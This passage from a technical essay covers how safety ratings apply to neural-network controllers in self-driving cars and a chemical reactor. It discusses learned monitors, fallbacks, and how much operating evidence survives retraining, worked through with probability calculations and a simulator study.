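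Hodge and colleagues warn that even a detector that is right 99% of the time does not guarantee safety. For now, these detectors are more useful as part of the ordinary controller. They can slow the truck down when its camera images look unusual, and the company can measure whether the laser scanner then has to act less often.

### Uncertainty estimates

Designers can also estimate a network's uncertainty. One method trains several networks and uses the differences between their outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Another runs the same network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Neither gives a guarantee, since networks trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer.

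Conformal prediction can bound a network's error with a guaranteed minimum probability. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a pedestrian, and engineers compare its estimates with the true distances in 999 new images and find that the 990th smallest error is 4 m. If the next image comes from the same source, the true distance will be within 4 m of the estimate with a probability of at least 99%. This holds for any network, however badly trained, although a bad one will have a much wider margin.

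The guarantee is an average, so it could be 99.9% in daylight and 60% in fog. It also fails if road conditions differ from those in the 999 images. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in a million with this method would take about a million images. Conformal prediction is therefore a careful way to use statistical evidence, but a high rating still requires just as much of that evidence.

### Why a learned monitor needs the same evidence

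If only a neural network can recognise a pedestrian, a company might use a second network as the monitor. But the first network needed a monitor because nobody could show that it was reliable enough, and the second has the same problem.

Simple arithmetic shows how little testing the second network saves. Let F be the rate of dangerous errors by the learned driver, m the share that the monitor misses, and λ the rate of dangerous failures that the company can accept. The monitor must achieve m = λ/F. By the 3/p rule, the company has to see it catch 3/m errors without a miss. The driver makes F errors an hour, so collecting them takes

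(3/m) / F = 3/λ hours

If the driver makes one error in 1,000 hours and the limit is 10⁻⁶ an hour, the monitor must catch 3,000 errors in a row, which would take 3 million hours of driving to collect. Testing the driver and monitor together as a single system would take just as long. A better driver would not shorten the test, because the monitor could miss a larger share of the driver's errors but those errors would take longer to collect.

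Engineers can verify a conventional monitor by reading its logic or proving it correct, without waiting for the driver to fail. They can verify a learned monitor without waiting for such failures only if its task is much easier than the driver's. For example, it might be a small network that takes a few measurements as input, or it might be allowed to reject anything doubtful because stopping does little harm. The company could also create the driver's errors in a simulator, but then it has to show that the simulated errors resemble real ones. If the monitor and the driver learned from similar data, they may also share many of their errors.

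### Systems that cannot simply stop

The truck can stop at any moment and the reactor can close its feed, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the accident its monitor was meant to prevent. According to the safety report of NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software for self-driving cars, a driver-assistance system (Level 2) that fails can return control to the driver. At Levels 3 and 4, the car must instead keep operating safely until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition", such as being parked at the roadside.

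To reach the roadside, the fallback has to drive through a gap in the traffic and check that nobody is standing there. It may need the same kind of learned perception as the main system. If fog caused the main system to fail, the fallback may fail for the same reason.

False alarms also become a safety problem. Suppose the monitor stops the car needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of those stops causes a serious collision. False alarms alone then cause 10⁻⁶ serious collisions an hour, which is the whole SIL 2 allowance and leaves none for the learned driver's own mistakes.

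The fallback does have the advantage of driving only briefly. If it takes over once in 1,000 hours, it can fail dangerously in one takeover in 1,000 and still meet the same limit. Testers could check this with 3,000 realistic takeovers of a minute each, or about 50 hours of driving. The tests would have to include the conditions that make the main driver fail, which are hard to reproduce. Designers can also make the fallback's task easier by having the car slow down early, stay in its lane, or avoid roads without a hard shoulder.

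### How carmakers combine the two

Self-driving car companies have not settled on learning alone. Waymo (2025), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, described a generative model that produces the car's trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), a Waymo executive said that better AI alone is not enough to deploy such cars safely at scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, which protects its long head start, but its design is consistent with it.

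Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the second layer as a "hard backstop" that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. But this layer is itself "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Even if the limits are fixed rules, at least part of the check depends on learned components, so the problem of evidence applies to this layer too.

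NVIDIA uses two complete systems side by side. *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* (Kani) describes an end-to-end model, which turns sensor data directly into a driving plan, alongside a "parallel classical safety stack". The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this design. NVIDIA describes the car's system as Level 2++, so a human driver still supervises it. The table shows the level that the companies' descriptions give each part.

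| Part | How the maker describes it | Level given |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's operating system | Isolates critical functions from faults | ASIL D |
| NVIDIA's rule-based functions, including emergency braking | Designed to behave within defined bounds | none |
| NVIDIA's conventional perception and planning | "Safety-certified" | none |
| NVIDIA's end-to-end model | Handles complex and rare situations | none |
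| Waymo's driving model | Generates the trajectories | none |
| Waymo's validation layer | Separate and AI-based | none |

The only integrity level in the table belongs to the operating system. NVIDIA says this system keeps failures away from the vehicle's controls. That is valuable, but a rated computer's level does not cover the plans of the network that runs on it. The CLA's award from Euro NCAP, which tests new cars, reflects crash protection and driver assistance in standard tests and is not an integrity level.

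The "classical" stack may still contain learned components. NVIDIA's safety report says that the earlier, modular approach to self-driving used several deep neural networks for perception. If the classical stack still uses such networks to detect pedestrians, it is easier to inspect than an end-to-end model, but an assessor would have to judge its perception on statistical evidence too. NVIDIA's newest description, *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, pairs the driving model with "independent safety checks". An assessor would want to know whether those checks use different sensors and training data from the driving model.

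### Rely on statistics, or withhold the rating?

Some engineers conclude that functions like these must rest on statistical evidence from the learned part. *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), an opinion article in Embedded Computing Design by a safety architect in the chip industry, for example, interprets the new car standard as requiring developers to show that the AI behaves safely across representative real conditions. Under this interpretation, certification moves closer to measurement than to proof.

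A large fleet can realistically collect enough hours to test for the lower safety levels, provided that its software stays the same. A SIL 2 test requires 3 million hours without a failure, and Waymo's 200 million miles amount to nearly 7 million hours at 30 miles an hour. SIL 3 would require ten times as many hours as SIL 2.

The other conclusion is that nobody should rate such functions at high levels yet. Other engineers use a rating to decide how much additional protection they can leave out, so a rating without evidence can make a system less safe. Withholding the rating does not keep the technology off the road, since driverless taxis already operate with no published integrity level for their driving model. Human drivers have never had one either, and regulators can instead compare the injury rates of driverless taxis and human drivers.

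The two positions are compatible because one concerns what kind of evidence counts and the other concerns how much of it exists. A claim of SIL 1, and perhaps SIL 2, could be reasonable for a frozen system with a long record that is restricted to low speeds and good conditions. The detection rates of 2025 and 2026 cannot support a claim of SIL 3 for recognising pedestrians in mixed traffic.

Training matters more here than it does for the reactor. When no simple monitor can detect that the network has missed a pedestrian, training the network to miss fewer directly prevents deaths. The company should therefore keep improving it, even if it takes years to show that the improvement justifies a higher assurance level.

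## Keeping the rating after retraining

Each time a company improves its network, it replaces the version that the assessor examined. In the illustrative reactor example, the company must run its ten reactors for three years without a demand to support a claim of 0.1 demands a year. If it retrains the network every year and the count restarts each time, it will never finish the test.

### Why the count goes back to zero

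Retraining may remove some of a network's faults and introduce others. The network's average score can rise while it gets worse at handling early runaways, as in an earlier example.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, contrast the development of learned systems with established practice, in which engineers change a safety-critical system as little as possible and document each change so that others can check it. Developers of learned systems tend to make frequent changes, and a reviewer can check almost nothing from a list of old and new parameters.

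IEC 61508 accepts evidence from past operation, called "proven in use", only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). Under that rule, the evidence no longer counts once a network is retrained, or once an unchanged network starts to receive colder feed.

Salako and his co-authors think one could reasonably call this too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less so. Their objection is strongest for conventional software, where an engineer can see that a change is small. Nobody has shown that harmful changes are equally rare when networks are retrained.

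The third edition of IEC 61508 revises the annex on proven in use, which Ladkin and Littlewood criticised. IEC's list of changes to Part 7 includes new wording, explanations and examples, but no looser rule for modified systems. Until the text is published, a company should assume that a retrained network starts with no operating record of its own.

### How much of an old record carries over

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how strongly the old system's record supports the reliability of its replacement when engineers believe the replacement is better. The result depends heavily on c, the assessors' confidence that the new system's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is no higher than the old one's.

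Suppose the network decides when the trip closes the valve and is allowed to contribute at most 0.0025 to the trip's PFD. The assessors are 99% sure that the old version's PFD was no more than 0.001. After retraining, they are 90% sure that the new version is no worse.

In the worst case, their 1% doubt and their 10% doubt do not overlap, so they can count on both beliefs being true with a probability of only 0.89. For the other 0.11, the method assumes the worst, which is a network that fails on every demand. Before any new tests, the expected PFD could therefore be as high as

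0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.11

This is 44 times the allowance, so the old record is of little use by itself. But a network that always fails cannot pass even one test. After n clean demands, the worst case is a network that is bad, but not so bad that it would probably have failed already. If z is the PFD of that network, the expected PFD is

[0.89 × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.11 × z × (1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.89 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.11 × (1 − z)ⁿ]

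where z takes whatever value makes the result largest. The table gives the results for three levels of confidence.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | No new tests | 10 clean demands | 100 clean demands | 1,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.021 | 0.0017 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.0051 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.028 | 0.0039 | 0.0013 |

With 90% confidence, the expected PFD falls below 0.0025 after 29 clean demands. With 50% confidence, it takes about 190. The zero-failure rule required 1,200 to show with 95% confidence that the PFD is below the limit, which is a stronger claim than that the expected PFD is below it.

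No number of clean demands brings the result below 0.001, because the assessors never said that the old network might be better than that. They could remove this floor by giving some probability to the old network being perfect. In one of the paper's examples, a 50% belief in perfection lowers the result after 1,000 demands from 0.00104 to 0.00036. That belief might be reasonable for a trip that compares a temperature with 180 °C, but is hard to justify for most networks.

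The figure for c is also hard to justify. Programmers fixing a bug succeed more often than they make things worse, so Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious choice. A company could support a higher figure with its history of similar changes, but it would have to know the PFDs of many successive versions. Even 50% assumes that retraining helps at least as often as it hurts on the demands that matter, and the company can't infer that from a rising average score.

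Even if assessors are certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, it is optimistic to use the old system's probability distribution of PFDs as the prior for the new system and update it with the new tests. The change may have turned a very bad system into a moderately bad one, which is more likely to pass a test, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it seems. In one of the paper's cases, this method gives an expected PFD of about 9 × 10⁻⁶ after 100,000 clean demands, while the worst-case expected PFD is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

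### Changes that preserve more of the record

A longer safety record for the old system can even reduce confidence in the new one. Salako and colleagues consider a driverless car whose makers want to show a fatality rate below 10⁻⁸ per mile. Confidence in the new version rises with the old version's fatality-free miles up to about 500 million, then starts to fall. A record that long suggests the old car was exceptionally good, and someone who believes new versions are usually better may still doubt that this one is as good as an exceptional predecessor.

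The problem disappears if the new system is probably no worse than the old one, however good the old one was. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) calls this unconditional improvement. Its typical case is adding an independent monitor to a system that otherwise stays the same. Unless the designers have made a mistake, the monitor can prevent failures but not cause them. If assessors are 99% sure of that, and the old system has run long enough without failure, they can be almost 99% confident, before any new tests, that the new system meets its target.

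Retraining rarely qualifies, because the better the old network was, the more retraining could worsen it. The method also does not cover changes made for performance, such as retraining the reactor's network for a higher yield. A company can therefore keep much more of its record by adding a monitor than by retraining.

The same mathematics applies when the network stays the same but its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual practice of either keeping or discarding all the old evidence. In their example, a car that has driven in a city through the winter continues there in summer, when adverse scenarios fall from 14% of the total to 9%. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones,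 and more winter driving adds little.

Such a belief can also be wrong. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform in Ariane 5 because they assumed the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. The first Ariane 5 was lost within a minute of launch.

### A better driver and a less effective monitor

A company that relies on a monitor might hope to avoid the question of what an old record shows about the new network. It could measure once what share of dangerous situations the monitor misses, multiply that by the rate at which each new network causes them, and never test the monitor and network together again. Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this works.

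The controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to drive a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and saved at five stages of its training. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, was a conventional program with its own laser scanner. It tracked objects in front of the car, estimated their relative speed and braked when one came too close.

Each version of the network drove 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each, for a total of 2,400 trips. The easiest level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same commands with the monitor on. They let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car enough to avoid the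 crash by luck.

These are the results for the easiest traffic.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell by 42%, but its crash rate with the monitor rose slightly. The increase is small enough that it could be due to chance, but it appeared at all four traffic levels. It was largest with twice as many vehicles, where the stage 5 network crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 network when both ran without the monitor, but 18% more often when both ran with it.

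The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented. But the total rose, so the network must also have caused more crashes that the monitor could not prevent. Someone who assumed that the monitor would work as well at stage 5 as it had at stage 2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over all traffic levels, but the actual rate was 0.174.

The simulated car was far worse than any real product, and the study followed a single training run, so we can't tell from it how common the effect is. The study also left out crashes that the monitor might cause by braking needlessly. But one counterexample refutes the assumption that a safer controller always makes a safer vehicle. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the controller and monitor together after every change.

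### The same effect in the reactor

Suppose the old network causes one demand a year on the trip. Nearly all demands are slow runaways, and the trip misses 0.03% of them. One in 1,000 is a fast runaway, and the trip misses 20% of those. The developers then retrain the network, and demands fall to 0.1 a year.

| | Old network | Retrained, no extra fast runaways | Retrained, more fast runaways |
|---|---|---|---|
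| Slow runaways a year | 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.09 |
| Fast runaways a year | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Share of demands that the trip misses | 0.05% | 0.23% | 2.0% |
| Burst vessels | one in 2,000 years | one in 4,400 years | one in 490 years |

In the middle column, training has only removed slow runaways. The trip misses a larger share of the remaining runaways, but the plant is safer. In the last column, the network has also learned to raise the yield by feeding the reactor faster. This leaves more unreacted material in the vessel, so upsets are rare but a larger share of them are fast. Demands have fallen by a factor of 10 and the trip's miss rate has risen by a factor of 40, so the vessel bursts four times as often.

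The trip's log would look excellent in both cases. If the company assumed that the trip still missed 0.05% of demands, it would predict one burst in 20,000 years and might even replace its SIL 3 trip with a SIL 2 one. To notice the problem, the company has to record how fast the temperature was rising at each demand and how much margin was left when the trip finished.

A trip that can handle the worst commands any network could give does not have this problem, because retraining cannot produce an upset that is harder to handle than those its designers allowed for. The company then only needs to show that the worst case has not changed. Terrosi's driving monitor was not guaranteed to handle the worst case, and neither are most monitors for vehicles in traffic.

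### Learning during operation

A network that keeps learning in service is a new design after every update. If the reactor's network adjusted its parameters after each eight-hour batch, no version would have a record longer than one batch. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, similarly warns that continuous improvement gradually moves a function away from the behaviour that people tested. It therefore restricts learning in service to systems that cannot affect safety (level D), such as the delivery scheduler.

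This restriction is sensible even for an ordinary controller with an independent trip (level C), and the driving experiment shows why. A controller that changes every day can change the kinds of demand the trip receives, and nobody would have tested the trip against the new kinds.

Reinforcement learning adds a more direct danger, because the algorithm learns by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. TR 5469 warns against letting a system explore at random while it is connected to a dangerous process. In the reactor, the algorithm might try reducing the cooling at 170 °C.

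The plant can still change after the network is frozen. The inputs may drift, for example when a technician fits a new sensor with a different bias. The right response to the same inputs may also change, for example if a new catalyst makes 165 °C dangerous. The company can watch for both, collect data from the plant, retrain the network offline and release a new frozen version. Each release brings its own risks, so engineers must know when it is safe to switch versions and be able to detect a failed update.

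### What to repeat after a change

IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before engineers modify a safety-related system. They list everything the change could affect and decide what to check again. Because retraining can affect every command, they have to treat the whole network as changed. They can still exempt parts outside the network, such as the trip's wiring, from being checked again.

The table lists suggested steps to repeat after three kinds of change. "Changed data" means new training data or a corrected simulator, and either one normally leads to new parameters too.

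| Evidence | New parameters only | Changed data or simulator | Same network, new operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Look for new kinds of upset | Look for new kinds of upset | Repeat |
| Checks of the data and simulator | Keep | Repeat | Extend to the new conditions |
| Proofs | Repeat | Repeat, with the corrected plant model | Keep if they cover the new conditions |
| Tests of dangerous situations | Repeat all | Repeat all and add the new cases | Add the new conditions |
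| Tests of network and trip together | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| The trip's setting | Check against the new upsets | Recalculate if it came from the same simulator | Recalculate |
| Failure-free record | Restart or discount | Restart or discount, and drop results from the faulty simulator | Recalculate for the new mix of situations |

If developers find an error in the simulator, they should review the evidence even if they do not retrain the network, because every test result from that simulator is now in doubt.

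The quickest checks should come first. The developers freeze the new version, record the exact data and settings that produced it, and rerun the proofs, which may take minutes for a small network. Testers then run it through the dangerous situations, each with its own pass mark, so that better results on routine batches cannot hide a worse result on early runaways. If it passes, they simulate upsets with the trip connected, count the demands on the trip, sort them by type and compare them with those the old version caused. It is worth recalculating the failure rate and putting the network into service only after these tests.

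The staged approach described earlier for aircraft also suits a retrained network, which can start on one reactor. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose this approach for driverless cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Salako and Muhammad describe how such plans rely on cautious predictions for a limited period ahead.

Suppose the retrained network causes one demand a year instead of 0.1, and the trip has a PFD of 0.005. Running the network on one reactor for three months would create a 0.125% chance of a burst vessel, a quarter of what the company tolerates in a year across its ten reactors. If it ran on all ten for those three months, the chance would be 1.25%, two and a half times that allowance.

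Three months without a demand on one reactor is still weak evidence because, at 95% confidence, it rules out only rates above 12 demands a year. A company that plans to retrain every year may do better to keep a SIL 3 trip and claim no risk reduction for the network. It would still have to test each new version with the trip, but not wait years to re-establish a demand rate.
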